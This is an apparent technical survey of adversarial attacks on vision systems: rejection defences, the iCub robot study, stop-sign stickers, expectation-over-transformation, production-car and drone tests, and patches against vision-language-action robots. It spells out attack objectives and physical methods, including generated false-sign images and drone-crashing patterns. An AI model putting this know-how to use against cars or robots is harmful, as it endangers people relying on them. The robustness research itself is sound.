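| Confidence-calibrated, no rejection | 73.6% | 0% | 26.4% |
| Confidence-calibrated, threshold 0.3 | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 16 yes-or-no networks, no correction | 80.5% | 18.5% | 1.0% |
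| 16 yes-or-no networks, up to three corrections | 93.4% | 2.5% | 4.1% |
| 16 ordinary networks, unanimous vote | 62.8% | 32.1% | 5.1% |

The confidence-calibrated network rejects all of these images, including the 73.6% that it would have classified correctly without the threshold. This is a perfect result if a rejection counts as a success, but useless if the user needs an answer. Which matters more depends on what happens after a rejection. A person may be available to check the image, or a robot may have to stop.

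Correction also made the 16 yes-or-no networks accept more random noise images as digits, which the table doesn't show. They accepted 0.12% of these images without correction and 32.86% with three corrections. At a budget of 0.3, even the version without correction accepted wrong answers for 43.5% of the transferred images.

A score also can't be interpreted without the false-alarm rate, the share of unaltered images that the classifier wrongly rejects. In Yang and colleagues' high-confidence test, the Mahalanobis detector caught 93% of adversarial images at a false-alarm rate of 10%, but only 51% at 1%. Comparisons should therefore use the same rate for every defence. The tester should set the rejection threshold on separate unaltered images before the attack begins, as Stutz and colleagues do, because a threshold tuned on the adversarial test images would make the defence look better than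 it is.

The evaluations above define the rejection rate for unaltered images in different ways. Stutz and colleagues allow the classifier to reject 1% of the unaltered images that it would have classified correctly. Sotgiu and colleagues allow it to reject 10% of all unaltered images, including those it would have misclassified. A 10% rate may be tolerable for a filter with human reviewers, but a camera system that processes 30 images a second would reject three every second.

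The attacker must target the classifier and the rejection rule together. If a separate detector accepts images with a suspicion score below some limit, the search should maximise whichever is smaller, the wrong class's lead or the amount by which the suspicion score is below the limit. Both must be positive for an attack to succeed. Attacking the classifier first and then checking the detector can miss successful attacks, because the detector may reject the most confident error but accept a less confident one. The usual checks on attack strength apply to the combined search.

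Extra outputs can still mislead standard tests. The dummy classes that led AutoAttack to overstate DUCAT's robustness work somewhat like a rejection class.

On CIFAR-10, rejection has not replaced ordinary adversarial training. Under the rule that accepts 99% of correctly classified images, two published adversarially trained networks had robust errors of 43.5% and 45.1% at an L-infinity budget of 0.03, compared with 68.4% for the confidence-calibrated network. The adversarially trained networks were also larger, so the training method may not explain the whole difference. The MeanSparse network at the top of the RobustBench ranking has an even lower robust error at a slightly larger budget of 8/255, without rejecting any images.

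## The test on the iCub humanoid robot

The iCub is a humanoid robot used as an open platform for research on learning machines. Melis and colleagues attacked its object-recognition system with maximum-confidence adversarial examples and measured how much a simple rejection rule helped defend it. They present their study as the first to show that robot vision based on deep learning is vulnerable to such images. Sotgiu and colleagues later extended the rejection rule to several layers of a network.

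### How the iCub learns an object

Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues (2015), in *Teaching iCub to recognize objects using deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, describe the system under attack. A person stands in front of the robot, says the name of an object and moves it around in front of the cameras. The robot processes each camera frame in three steps:

1. A motion-detection routine locates the moving object, and the software crops the frame around it.
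2. A deep network converts the crop into 4,096 deep features.
3. A much smaller classifier converts the features into one score for each object the robot knows, and predicts the object with the highest score.

The robot then asks the teacher whether the answer was right. If it was wrong, the teacher gives the correct name and the robot updates its classifier, adding a class if the object is new.

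The update changes only the small classifier in step 3, because training a deep network takes far more images than a short lesson provides and more computing power than the robot has on board. For 28 objects, a linear version of the small classifier needs only 28 lists of 4,096 weights, or about 115,000 numbers, and the original software could adjust them for each new example without repeating the earlier training.

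The deep network in step 2 was CaffeNet, a publicly available relative of AlexNet that its makers had trained on ImageNet. The robot uses it unchanged, so lessons don't affect how the iCub converts pixels into features. Any weakness in that conversion remains however many lessons the robot receives.

### The images

The iCubWorld28 dataset contains 28 objects in seven categories: cups, plates, soaps, sponges, sprayers, and bottles of dishwashing and laundry detergent. Each category has four objects, such as cup1 to cup4. On each of four days, the team that built the system recorded 220 training and 220 test images of every object, about 50,000 images in all (Pasquale, Ciliberto and colleagues, *Real-world Object Recognition with Off-the-shelf Deep Conv Nets*, 2015). Melis and colleagues put the total at about 20,000 and don't explain the difference.

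The robot was not very accurate even without an attacker. Trained on 100 images per object from a single day, the original classifier correctly labelled about 67% of that day's test images. A classifier trained on the first day's images and tested on the third day's was only 37.2% accurate. Melis and colleagues replaced the original classifier with a linear one, which performed almost identically in their comparison.

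Much of the difficulty comes from telling apart objects in the same category, such as two cups. Melis and colleagues therefore also used a reduced set, iCubWorld7, with one object from each category.

For the attacks, Melis and colleagues used the first 100 images of each object for training and 100 for testing, which gives 2,800 test images for the larger dataset and 700 for the smaller one. The robot saved an image about every 0.09 seconds, so 100 consecutive images cover only about nine seconds of video. The larger test set may therefore amount to 28 short clips full of near-duplicates, although the researchers averaged their results over several divisions of the data.

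### Three classifiers and a rejection rule

Melis and colleagues compared three support vector machines (SVMs) on the same deep features: a linear SVM, an SVM with an RBF kernel, and the RBF version with a rejection rule added. Each had one two-class classifier per object, which gave a positive score for that object and a negative score for anything else.

Without the rejection rule, the object with the highest score wins even if every score is negative. With it, the prediction is

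$$c^\star = \arg\max_k f_k(x), \quad \text{only if } f_{c^\star}(x) > 0$$

and the robot rejects the image otherwise. Here are two invented images and three of the objects:

| Position of the features | Cup | Detergent | Sponge | RBF SVM | RBF SVM with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near the cup training images | 0.4 | −0.7 | −0.9 | Cup | Cup |
| Far from all training images | −0.2 | −0.5 | −0.6 | Cup | Rejected |

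Each two-class classifier also adds a constant to its score. Far from all the training images, their contributions to an RBF score are close to zero and only the constant remains, so the rule works there as long as every object's constant is negative.

How tightly the rule encloses each class depends on how quickly the contributions fade. Melis and colleagues chose that rate to maximise accuracy on ordinary images, without considering security. They also tried a stricter version of the rule, shifting each constant until the two-class classifiers missed 5% more images of their own objects.

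Rejection suits the iCub better than it suits many other machines, because the robot can ask its teacher to name the object. The rule doesn't distinguish an attack from an object the robot has never been taught, but asking is a sensible response to both.

### How accuracy fell

The attacker had full knowledge of the system and ran projected gradient descent on the score margin, with L2 budgets up to 250. Melis and colleagues ran both error-generic and error-specific attacks. For the error-specific ones, they changed the target object in each repetition and averaged the results.

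The results appear as accuracy curves, without a table of values. The linear and RBF classifiers lost accuracy at a similar rate as the budget grew. The rejecting classifier lost accuracy more slowly in most cases. A stricter threshold slowed the decline considerably but also caused more errors on unaltered images.

At small budgets, the rejecting classifier's accuracy rose. Melis and colleagues suggest that even slight adversarial changes moved the images into blind spots, far from the training data, where the rule rejected them. Larger changes moved the features into another object's region, and accuracy fell.

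That is probably what happened, but the rise isn't a gain in robustness, since accuracy under a perfect attack can never increase with the budget. The explanation also works only if a rejection counts as correct on altered images, as it did in Sotgiu and colleagues' test. Suppose 100 images give these results under the same scoring, which counts rejections of unaltered images as errors:

| | Right object | Rejected | Wrong object | Reported accuracy |
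|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered images | 70 | 10 | 20 | 70% |
| After a small change | 55 | 38 | 7 | 93% |

The reported accuracy rises by 23 points even though the robot names fewer objects correctly. Ten of those points come from the change in how rejections count. The other 13 come from the attack itself, which pushed 13 already misclassified images into a region where the classifier rejected them. A competent attacker would have left those images alone, and all 20 errors would have remained.

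The attack's objective probably contributes to this. Like the one Sotgiu and colleagues used later, it does not require the wrong object to get the positive score the robot needs to accept it. An attack with that added requirement might have lowered the rejecting classifier's curve sooner, so the published curves may overstate the defence's robustness.

The iCub study reports that its rejection defence brought a strong improvement in most cases. But Biggio and Roli, who co-wrote the study, later concluded in a survey that rejection was effective only against small changes and caused some additional errors when nobody was attacking.

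### A detergent classified as a cup

One published example starts with a photograph of a laundry-detergent bottle, which the attacker wants the robot to label as a particular cup. The table gives Melis and colleagues' results at each L2 distance. The last column was calculated for this report by dividing each distance by 221.7, the square root of 49,152, which is the number of values in a 128 by 128 colour image. The calculation assumes brightness values from 0 to 255.

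| L2 change | Where the attacker made it | Predicted object | Typical change per value, in grey levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Whole image | Laundry detergent | 0.45 |
| 250 | Whole image | Cup | 1.1 |
| 290 | Whole image | Cup | 1.3 |
| 500 | Whole image | Cup | 2.3 |
| 2,226 | Bottle's label only | Cup | Depends on the label's size |

The assumption about the scale is fairly safe. If brightness ran from 0 to 1, turning a completely black image white would be a change of only 221.7, so a change of 500 would be impossible. The image size is less certain, because the text gives 128 by 128 pixels but the axes on the published pictures extend past 200 in both directions. A larger image would make the typical changes even smaller.

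Biggio and Roli report that the changes to the bottle are barely visible even above a distance of about 150 to 200. On the same assumptions, a distance of 200 corresponds to 0.9 grey levels per value. The altered object still looks like a bottle and does not resemble a cup.

Melis and colleagues describe 290 as the minimum change that fools the system, but the system already classifies the same bottle as a cup at 250. They may have used different classifiers for the two results, or their search may have missed the true minimum. For this image, the change needed was between 100 and 250.

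An attacker with a printed sticker could change only the label. Restricting the change in this way raised the distance to 2,226, more than seven times the distance when the whole image could be changed. If the label covered a tenth of the picture, each pixel value in the label would typically change by about 32 grey levels. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that a person can spot this change more easily than one spread over the whole image.

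### From pixels to features

To find out why such small changes work, Melis and colleagues altered each training image by an L2 distance of 10 and measured how far its deep features moved. Random changes moved the features by 0.022 on average (standard deviation 0.002). Adversarial changes of the same size moved them about 108 times as far, by 2.386 on average (standard deviation 0.386).

They conclude that the network violates the smoothness assumption, the usual expectation in machine learning that similar inputs have similar representations. They also conclude that the images lie very close to the decision boundary in the adversarial direction.

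The ratio of 108 is weaker evidence for this than it looks, because part of it comes from the large number of pixels. A linear score calculated from 49,152 values is as smooth as a function can be, yet a change along its gradient moves the score about 222 times as far as a typical random change of the same length. This is because a random change points almost entirely in directions that don't affect the score. A large gap between random and adversarial changes would therefore appear even in a very smooth system.

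Whether 2.386 is a large shift in feature space depends on the distance between classes, which Melis and colleagues don't report. The shift would be huge if the features of a detergent and a cup were typically 5 apart, but small if they were typically 100 apart. The detergent bottle kept its label at an image distance of 100, ten times the image distance used in this measurement, so at least that image was not extremely close to the boundary. The accuracy curves are better evidence of fragility because they show changes in the robot's answers.

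A distance of 10 is also too small for an attacker to use in practice. On the same assumptions as before, it averages 0.045 grey levels per value. If the original image has whole-number brightness values, rounding the altered image to whole numbers would erase nearly all of the change. If the values are not whole numbers, perhaps because the software resized the crop, rounding alone adds a distance of about 64, more than six times the adversarial change. This figure is also calculated. Rounding errors are spread evenly between −0.5 and 0.5, so their typical size is 0.29, and 0.29 times 221.7 is about 64.

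Rounding matters much less for the changes that fooled the robot. At a distance of 200 to 250, many pixel values change by a full grey level or more. The rounding error is also close to random, and random changes barely affect the features. Someone could therefore save the attacks shown in the curves in an ordinary image file, whereas the measurement at 10 shows how sensitive the network is.

### Why a better last stage is not enough

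Melis and colleagues regard blind-spot examples as a weakness of the classifier, and indistinguishable examples as a weakness of the features. The small classifier receives only the features, which are 4,096 numbers for each picture. If an altered picture of a detergent has the same numbers as a real picture of a cup, any classifier that uses those numbers must give both pictures the same answer, so retraining the last stage can't separate them.

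This also limits what the teacher can do. Suppose the iCub calls an altered detergent bottle a cup, and the teacher corrects it. The robot now has a training example with the features of a cup and the label "detergent". Learning from it could make the robot mislabel real cups, and the attacker can still use the unchanged network to find another image.

The argument is sound for features that match exactly, but the study doesn't measure how closely they matched. Its evidence is indirect. The rejecting classifier accepts only images whose features are fairly near the training data, and it accepted the altered images at large budgets. The kernel setting determines how near the features must be, and Melis and colleagues selected it from a range whose widest kernel reaches 100 times as far as its narrowest.

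As a remedy, they recommend training the deep network so that small changes to an image cause only small changes to its features. One existing method penalised a network when two similar images had very different features, but its designers had tried it only on small distortions. Another suggestion was to enforce a minimum margin during training. Biggio and Roli repeat in their survey the conclusion that a repair has to reach the deeper layers of the network.

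Deep Neural Rejection is a possible alternative to retraining that leaves the network unchanged. It also uses earlier layers, so the argument about identical features doesn't apply to it. But its advantage over the last-layer rule was small, so the recommendation to retrain still looks right.

### What the test left out

The network is the most dated part of the study. CaffeNet follows a design from 2012, and its makers trained it without any defence against adversarial examples. An obvious follow-up would be to repeat the attacks with the same small classifiers, using features from an adversarially trained network. Changing only the features would directly test the study's main conclusion that they cause the vulnerability.

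White-box access is a more realistic assumption here than for many systems. Anyone could download CaffeNet, so an attacker could know the largest part of the iCub's vision system exactly. The attacker would lack only the small classifier that the robot had learned from its teacher. A surrogate trained on photographs of similar objects might be good enough, but Melis and colleagues didn't test this.

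The still images are a bigger limitation. The attacker altered each picture after the robot had cropped it. In real life, this would require access to the robot's software, and someone with that access could change the classifier's answer directly. An attacker who can touch only the object has to deal with crops that shift from frame to frame. The original classifier was already sensitive to cropping. In the tests by Pasquale and colleagues, a classifier trained on crops of 120 by 120 pixels was 73.9% accurate on similar crops but only 50.8% on crops of 220 by 220. An adversarial pattern computed for one crop might be at least as sensitive.

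The system can also report the most frequent label over as many as 50 frames, or about four seconds, rather than the label from a single frame. If each frame had a 70% chance of being classified correctly and the errors were independent, a majority vote would be right 78% of the time with three frames and 97% with 21. Errors on frames from the same video are not independent, so the real improvement is smaller.

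Voting across frames would defeat an attacker who could alter only a few of them, but it could make things worse when an altered object stays in view, because a wrong label given to most of the frames would win the vote. The result also depends on whether the errors agree. If 40% of the frames are labelled correctly and the rest are split equally between "cup" and "sponge", the correct label still wins, but if an error-specific attack turned the same 60% into "cup", then "cup" would win. The study's accuracy figures for single images can't show which of these would happen.

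Melis and colleagues measured wrong labels on photographs. The robot did not act on those labels, although the study opens with the danger of robots that have physical contact with people. The team did not build a physical adversarial object either, but argued that one was feasible. They cited experiments in which altered images still fooled a classifier after being printed and photographed, and others in which patterned glasses fooled face recognition.

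An attacker could also target the robot through its teacher, which the study mentions only as future work. A malicious teacher could spoil what the robot learns by giving it a few wrong labels. The rejection rule might even make this easier, since each rejection leads the robot to ask for another label.

### Later tests on similar robots

Nobody appears to have published another adversarial test of the iCub since 2017. Melis and colleagues ended their paper that year by criticising the lack of a comprehensive, standardised way to evaluate the security of such systems. Object detectors still lack one. These systems locate and name objects in a picture, combining the roles of the iCub's motion detection and its classifier. In *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness and Adversarial Training Strategies for Object Detection*, Winter, Martini and colleagues (2026) write that defences for detectors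 lag behind those for classifiers, and attribute this to the lack of standardised evaluation.

Newer tests include the physical parts that the iCub study left out. *Beyond the Patch* (2026) tested an attack on a Fetch robot that chose its arm movements using images from a camera on its wrist. Researchers placed a specially patterned cylinder or cube in the scene and recorded which object the robot reached for. A reach counted only if the gripper came within 10 cm of an object and was closer to it than to any other. The attack remained effective when the patterned object moved during the task, and when other objects hid 40% to 70% of it.

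## Altered objects seen through a camera

In the iCub test, Melis and colleagues altered each picture after the camera took it. Someone who puts a sticker on a real detergent bottle controls only how the bottle looks. The printer, the light, the camera and the robot's cropping software all change the pixel values before the classifier receives them.

Printers can't produce every colour, and they print others slightly inaccurately. From farther away, the object covers fewer pixels and fine patterns blur together. A camera may not register very small changes. A new angle squeezes the pattern, and a different crop shifts and rescales it. The background also changes with the viewpoint, so the attacker can rely only on the object's surface.

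### What a photograph does to an attack

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016) altered ImageNet pictures, printed them on an office printer, photographed the pages by hand with a phone, and cropped the photos automatically. They did not adjust the alterations to account for the camera.

With an L-infinity budget of 16/255, the classifier's accuracy under a single-step attack was 36% both before and after the images were printed and photographed. Against an attack with many small steps, photographing the prints raised accuracy from 28% to 49%. In simulations, changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the errors from these two attacks. Blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the errors from attacks with many steps.

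*Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) cites earlier evidence that an attack's reliability can vary strongly from one camera to another. Some attacks have little effect even with a single camera. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), researchers computed a patch digitally against the object detector YOLOv3 and then used it in a real scene. The detector's average confidence in five objects fell only from 0.96 to 0.88, and almost all of that drop came from one of them, a cup.

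### Do confident errors survive better?

Suppose, for illustration, that moving the camera reduces the wrong class's score lead over the right class by 4 points. A wrong class that led by 1 point now trails by 3, so the error disappears, while one that led by 6 still leads by 2. This is why a physical attacker would want more than a narrow lead.

The argument assumes that the new view costs both errors the same 4 points. Kurakin and colleagues' results show that this can be wrong. They compared randomly chosen images with images on which the digital attack had already given a wrong class a probability of at least 80%. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the photograph undid, at a budget of 16/255:

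| Attack | Random images | Confident errors only |
|---|---|---|
| One step | 12.5% | 5.1% |
| Many steps, any wrong class | 40.4% | 60.0% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 72.2% | 87.5% |

Confident errors survived more often under the one-step attack and less often under the other two. Each group had only about 100 images, but the differences had the same direction at all four budgets tested. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that the many-step attacks reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values, which the photograph destroys. In the example's terms, an error might start with a lead of 6 and lose 8 when photographed.

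A classifier scoring the wrong class far above the others on an image file is weak evidence that the attack will work on a real object. The attacker needs the wrong class to stay ahead when the view changes.

### The objection from distance

Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, doubted that attackers could get one. They photographed stop signs from a car, altered the pictures with three standard attacks on the YOLO detector, and printed the signs on A4 paper. They then photographed the prints from two distances, which they considered equivalent to viewing a full-sized sign from a few metres away. These are the shares of signs that YOLO detected:

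| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| One-step attack | 57% | 29% |
| Attack with many steps | 29% | 27% |
| Szegedy and colleagues' method | 34% | 33% |

At 1.5 metres, the attacks no longer made any difference. Lu and colleagues concluded that a car would misread an altered sign only within a small range of distances and would make the right decision most of the time.

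The evidence is weaker than the title of their paper suggests. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so there were few detections left for the attacks to prevent. A separate test, with signs altered to fool a traffic-sign classifier instead of YOLO, gave one result in the opposite direction. After the one-step attack, YOLO detected 47% of these signs at 0.5 metres but only 7% at 1.5 metres, compared with 67% and 30% of the unaltered ones. That test used only 30 signs, but it suggests that a coarse pattern can work better from further away.

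The attacks were also designed to work on a single picture, not across viewpoints. Lu and colleagues recognised this limitation and asked whether anyone could construct an example that works under most viewing conditions.

### Optimising over many views

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that it was possible, at least against classifiers. Their method, expectation over transformation (EOT), searches for a pattern that works on average over a chosen range of views:

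$$\max_{x'} \; \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[\log P(y_t \mid t(x'))\big] - \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

Here $x$ is the original pattern, $x'$ is the altered one, and $t$ is a random transformation, such as a rotation combined with a change of lighting. $P(y_t \mid t(x'))$ is the probability of the target class in the transformed image. The second term penalises visible changes, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. At each step, the attacker draws a batch of random transformations, calculates the gradient with respect to $x'$ for each one, and updates $x'$ using the average.

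For a solid object, $t$ includes drawing the object in three dimensions. This is fairly simple because, once the pose and lighting are fixed, each pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's surface pattern, plus a constant. Athalye and colleagues used 40 views per step, reusing most of them to save time but including at least eight new ones each time.

The choice of what to average matters. Suppose a classifier has two classes, and an attacker must choose between two patterns that give the wrong class these leads:

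| Pattern | Lead from the front | Lead from the side | Average lead | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | −2 | 2 | −1.06 |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.22 |

The plain lead in score is a good objective for a single image but a poor one for a set of views. An attacker who maximises the average lead chooses the first pattern, which fails from the side. Maximising the average log-probability leads to the second pattern, which works from both positions, because log-probability penalises a failure more than it rewards extra confidence. Capping the lead, as Carlini and Wagner do, has a similar effect. If any lead above 2 counts as 2, the average is 0 for the first pattern and 1.5 for the second.

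Athalye and colleagues had a turtle and a baseball 3D-printed with adversarial surface patterns and took 100 photographs of each from many viewpoints. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. It labelled the altered turtle a rifle, the randomly chosen target, in 82% of the photographs, gave it another wrong label in 16%, and labelled it correctly in 2%. It labelled the altered baseball an espresso in 59% and labelled it correctly in 10%.

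Two objects are a small sample, but they show that an attack can survive a change in viewpoint. Athalye and colleagues found that making an attack work across a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object.

### The stop-sign stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Models*, applied the same idea to real road signs, using stickers. They confined the change to the stickers by multiplying it by a mask, a grid with ones where the stickers go and zeros everywhere else, so all other pixels keep their original values. Melis and colleagues had confined their simulated sticker for the iCub by setting pixel bounds, which has the same effect.

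The full search minimises

$$\lambda\,\|M\delta\|_p + \text{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{i}\big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M\delta)),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

where $M$ is the mask, $\delta$ the change, $f$ the classifier and $J$ its loss for the target class $y^*$. Each $x_i$ is a different picture of the sign, and $T_i$ moves the sticker to match the sign's position in that picture. Eykholt and colleagues used real photographs from various distances and angles as well as simulated variations, because simulation alone may miss some physical effects.

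The non-printability score (NPS) is a sum over the colours in the sticker. Each colour contributes the product of its distances from all the colours the printer can produce. A printable colour contributes nothing, because one of its distances is zero.

They also used the attack to decide where to put the stickers. They first searched the whole sign with an L1 penalty, which concentrates the change in a few places, then put the mask over those places and searched again with an L2 penalty. The attack in *The Outline of Deception* (2025) restricts the sticker to the edge of the sign, because drivers look mainly at the symbol in the middle.

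In the best-known test, Eykholt and colleagues put black and white stickers on a real stop sign to make a classifier label it "Speed Limit 45". They had trained the classifier to recognise 17 American signs, and it was 91% accurate on ordinary test images. In the laboratory, they photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees. The classifier labelled it "Speed Limit 45" in all 15 photographs. They then filmed the sign with a phone mounted on a car, starting about 250 feet away and driving at up to 20 miles per hour. They sampled every tenth frame of the video, and the classifier labelled the sign "Speed Limit 45" in 84.8% of those frames.

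Other versions did less well in the laboratory. Stickers made to look like graffiti produced the target label in 10 of the 15 positions. On a second classifier, new abstract stickers succeeded in 80% of the laboratory photographs and 87.5% of the sampled video frames.

The 100% result includes some positions where the wrong label led only narrowly. If the published confidences are softmax probabilities, the logarithm of the ratio of two confidences is the difference between the two classes' scores before the softmax. At 10 feet and straight ahead, "Speed Limit 45" had 77% and the runner-up 4%, a lead of about 3.0 in score. At 5 feet and 45 degrees, it had 37% and "Stop" had 31%, a lead of about 0.2. The lead was below 0.5 in four of the 15 positions, so a slightly different view could have corrected the classification there.

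Eykholt and colleagues first cropped every photograph by hand to match the images used in the search. When they cropped at random instead, keeping most of the sign in view, targeted success fell to 70% on the first classifier and 60% on the second. But the classifiers still gave a wrong answer 90% and 100% of the time, respectively, and any wrong answer may be dangerous when the sign is a stop sign.

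Fifteen positions also leave many conditions untested, and larger tests have the same problem. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) used 30 types of patch, five levels of light, three distances and angles from −90 to 90 degrees, but only 540 frames, an average of 18 per patch. That is barely enough to cover each combination of light and distance once.

Lu's group responded to the stickers with a second paper, *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017), which showed that the altered signs did not fool two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN. A detector has to find the sign itself and locates its edges imprecisely, so the attacker can't count on a neat crop. Eykholt and colleagues had claimed success only against classifiers, and reported that an improved version of their method could attack detectors too. Later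 tests on printed signs support this second claim. Whether fooling a detector also fools the car is still disputed.

### Why success per frame can mislead

A car records many frames as it approaches a sign, but its driver needs only one correct result. An attack's success per frame is the share of frames in which it works, while its success per encounter is the share of approaches in which the whole system gets the sign wrong.

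Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, found an important reason why the two differ. They displayed a sign in front of a stationary production car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove the car past where the sign had been. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory until they had passed that spot.

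An attack that hides a sign from such a car must therefore work at every moment when the car could detect and memorise it. An attack that makes a false sign appear needs to work only once. If the car has $m$ independent chances, and the attack succeeds at chance $j$ with probability $f_j$, then

$$P(\text{hide}) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} f_j, \qquad P(\text{appear}) = 1 - \prod_{j=1}^{m}(1 - f_j)$$

With five chances and a success rate of 50% at each, the hiding attack succeeds in 3% of encounters and the appearing attack in 97%.

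Wang and colleagues printed three kinds of altered stop sign, recorded them outdoors from up to 30 metres away, and measured how often each hid the sign from the detector it was designed to fool. SIB and FTE are the names of two later attacks. The encounter figures come from a calculation based on the formula above, averaged over three driving speeds and a range of times that a car might need to memorise a sign:

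| Hiding attack | Per frame, measured | Per encounter, calculated |
|---|---|---|
| Eykholt and colleagues' method | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

Eykholt and colleagues' method hid the sign from the detector in nearly every frame taken from more than 20 metres away, but in only 10% of frames taken from 5 to 10 metres away. A car that missed the sign from far away would probably detect it before passing.

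The calculation may overstate the difference, because neighbouring frames aren't independent. If the light or angle helps an attack in one frame, it will probably help in the next. A hiding attack may therefore succeed more often than the formula predicts, and an appearing attack less often.

Ordinary object tracking can protect a car too, even without a long memory. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) examined five hiding attacks that averaged about 45% success against the detector alone. None made the complete driving system run a stop sign at common speeds. At 30 miles per hour, for example, the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Under the SIB attack, the detector still found the sign in 90.4% of frames between 15 and 20 metres away, so the tracker did not lose it before the car had to brake.

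Some testers now measure how long an attack works without interruption. In *Towards Powerful and Practical Patch Attacks for 2D Object Detection* (2025), researchers taped a printed patch to a pedestrian's chest, filmed the person from a car, and timed how long the detector missed the person. With a blank sheet of paper in the same place, the detector found the person with more than 90% confidence, so covering the chest did not by itself cause the failure.

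### Tests on production cars

Wang and colleagues tried the three hiding attacks on four popular car models from 2023 and 2024. They had no access to the cars' software, so they designed the patterns on two public detectors and relied on the attacks transferring to the cars. They tested 30 combinations of sign, car, attack and detector, three times each. Two combinations, both using the stop sign against the same car, worked every time. The other 28 never worked, so the overall success rate was 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6% on academic models.

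Memory of earlier signs can't be the only reason for the low figure. One of the four cars showed no evidence of remembering signs and still resisted every attack, while the car that was fooled did remember them. Many of the attacks probably failed because they transferred poorly to unfamiliar software.

The tests also took place at 5 miles per hour on the roof of a car park. At that speed, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, compared with less than four seconds at 30 miles per hour. A slow car has many more chances to detect the sign, so the danger may be greater on an ordinary road than in Wang and colleagues' tests.

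Attacks that make a system report a sign that isn't there succeed much more often. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, used an image generator to create pictures that resemble advertisements or street art but are detected as a particular sign. They tested the pictures on the commercial systems of two leading car brands, driving past ten times in each scenario. The cars displayed the false sign, either a 5 km/h limit or a children's crossing, in 97% of passes.

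That figure is a rate per encounter, and one detection during a pass may be enough. Success per frame varied much more in Ma and colleagues' tests on public detectors. The older detector YOLO v4 responded to a false stop sign in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames between 25 and 30 metres. Success averaged 83.3% across all their physical tests.

The distance still matters if the attacker wants the car to brake. In a driving simulator, the new pictures caused an unnecessary stop in all ten runs. Earlier false signs caused none, because the simulated car recognised them too late.

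The difference between the 97% and the 6.67% is not evidence of a sudden improvement in attacks, because the 6.67% measures how often a car missed a real sign, which is a much harder goal for the attacker. The new pictures also have no perturbation budget, since the generator can produce any image, so they are closer to Nguyen and colleagues' fooling images than to a slightly altered photograph. In a survey, 21% of people thought they were looking at a real sign, compared with 90% for a genuine one, and only 41% thought the picture was likely to appear in daily life.

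### Drones and mobile robots

*FlyTrap* (2025) describes real flights with three consumer drones that follow a person by camera. Without access to the drones' software, the researchers used adversarial patterns to draw the drones closer to the target. In demonstrations, they caught one drone with a net and made another crash. The attack targets a tracker, which follows one object without necessarily classifying it, so the attack's success can't be compared directly with a classifier's error rate.

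*One Patch, Many Policies* (2026) reports that printed patches have also made robot arms fail at real tasks, but those arms used models that choose movements directly from images.

The evidence is weaker for robots that drive around. *Adversarial Attacks on Robot Localization Systems via Deep Feature Perturbation* (2026) tested a mobile robot and a drone outdoors. Both estimated their position by comparing camera frames with 500 stored pictures of the route. The attack caused several errors in these estimates while they were moving. But the researchers inserted the altered images into the software once a second and left the surroundings unchanged, so a real attacker would need access to the robot's computer, as in the iCub test.

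## Robots whose vision model chooses the actions

The iCub's vision system named objects, but Melis and colleagues did not use its output to move the robot. A vision-language-action model (VLA), by contrast, takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "pick up the alphabet soup and place it in the basket", and directly outputs the arm's next movement. After the arm moves, the camera takes a new picture and the model outputs another movement. This cycle often repeats hundreds of times in one task.

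Most attacks on these robots use a patch, a patterned area that covers a small part of the camera's view. As with the stop-sign stickers, the pattern can be almost anything, so the change to the image is limited mainly by the size of the patch.

### From images to movements

OpenVLA, the open-source model in many of these tests, sets seven numbers at each step. Three change the gripper's position, three change its orientation, and the last opens or closes it. For position and orientation, OpenVLA divides the permitted range of each number into 256 equal intervals, or bins, and treats each bin as a class. The arm makes the movement for the highest-scoring bin. Each step is therefore a series of classifications, each with its own softmax probabilities and score margin. An attacker can raise the probability of a chosen wrong bin much as in a targeted attack on a classifier.

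Unlike the classes of an image classifier, however, bins have an order. Wang, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*, point out that neighbouring bins differ by only about 0.007 in the robot's units, so an error of one bin hardly changes the movement. In this invented example, the right bin is 100:

| | Bin 100 | Bin 101 | Bin 200 | Movement |
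|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack 1 | 5% | 90% | 5% | Almost right |
| Attack 2 | 45% | 0% | 55% | Badly wrong |

Attack 1 causes a high-confidence error that does no harm, while attack 2 causes an error by a narrow margin that could ruin the task. A better margin would compare the highest score among the bins that would ruin the task with the highest score among the rest. This is difficult because the harmful bins change from one moment to the next.

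Other VLAs, such as π0 and RDT, generate a series of continuous movements instead of choosing from bins. They start from random numbers and refine them into movements over several rounds. These models have no class probabilities or score margins, so testers measure how far the movements deviate and how often the task fails.

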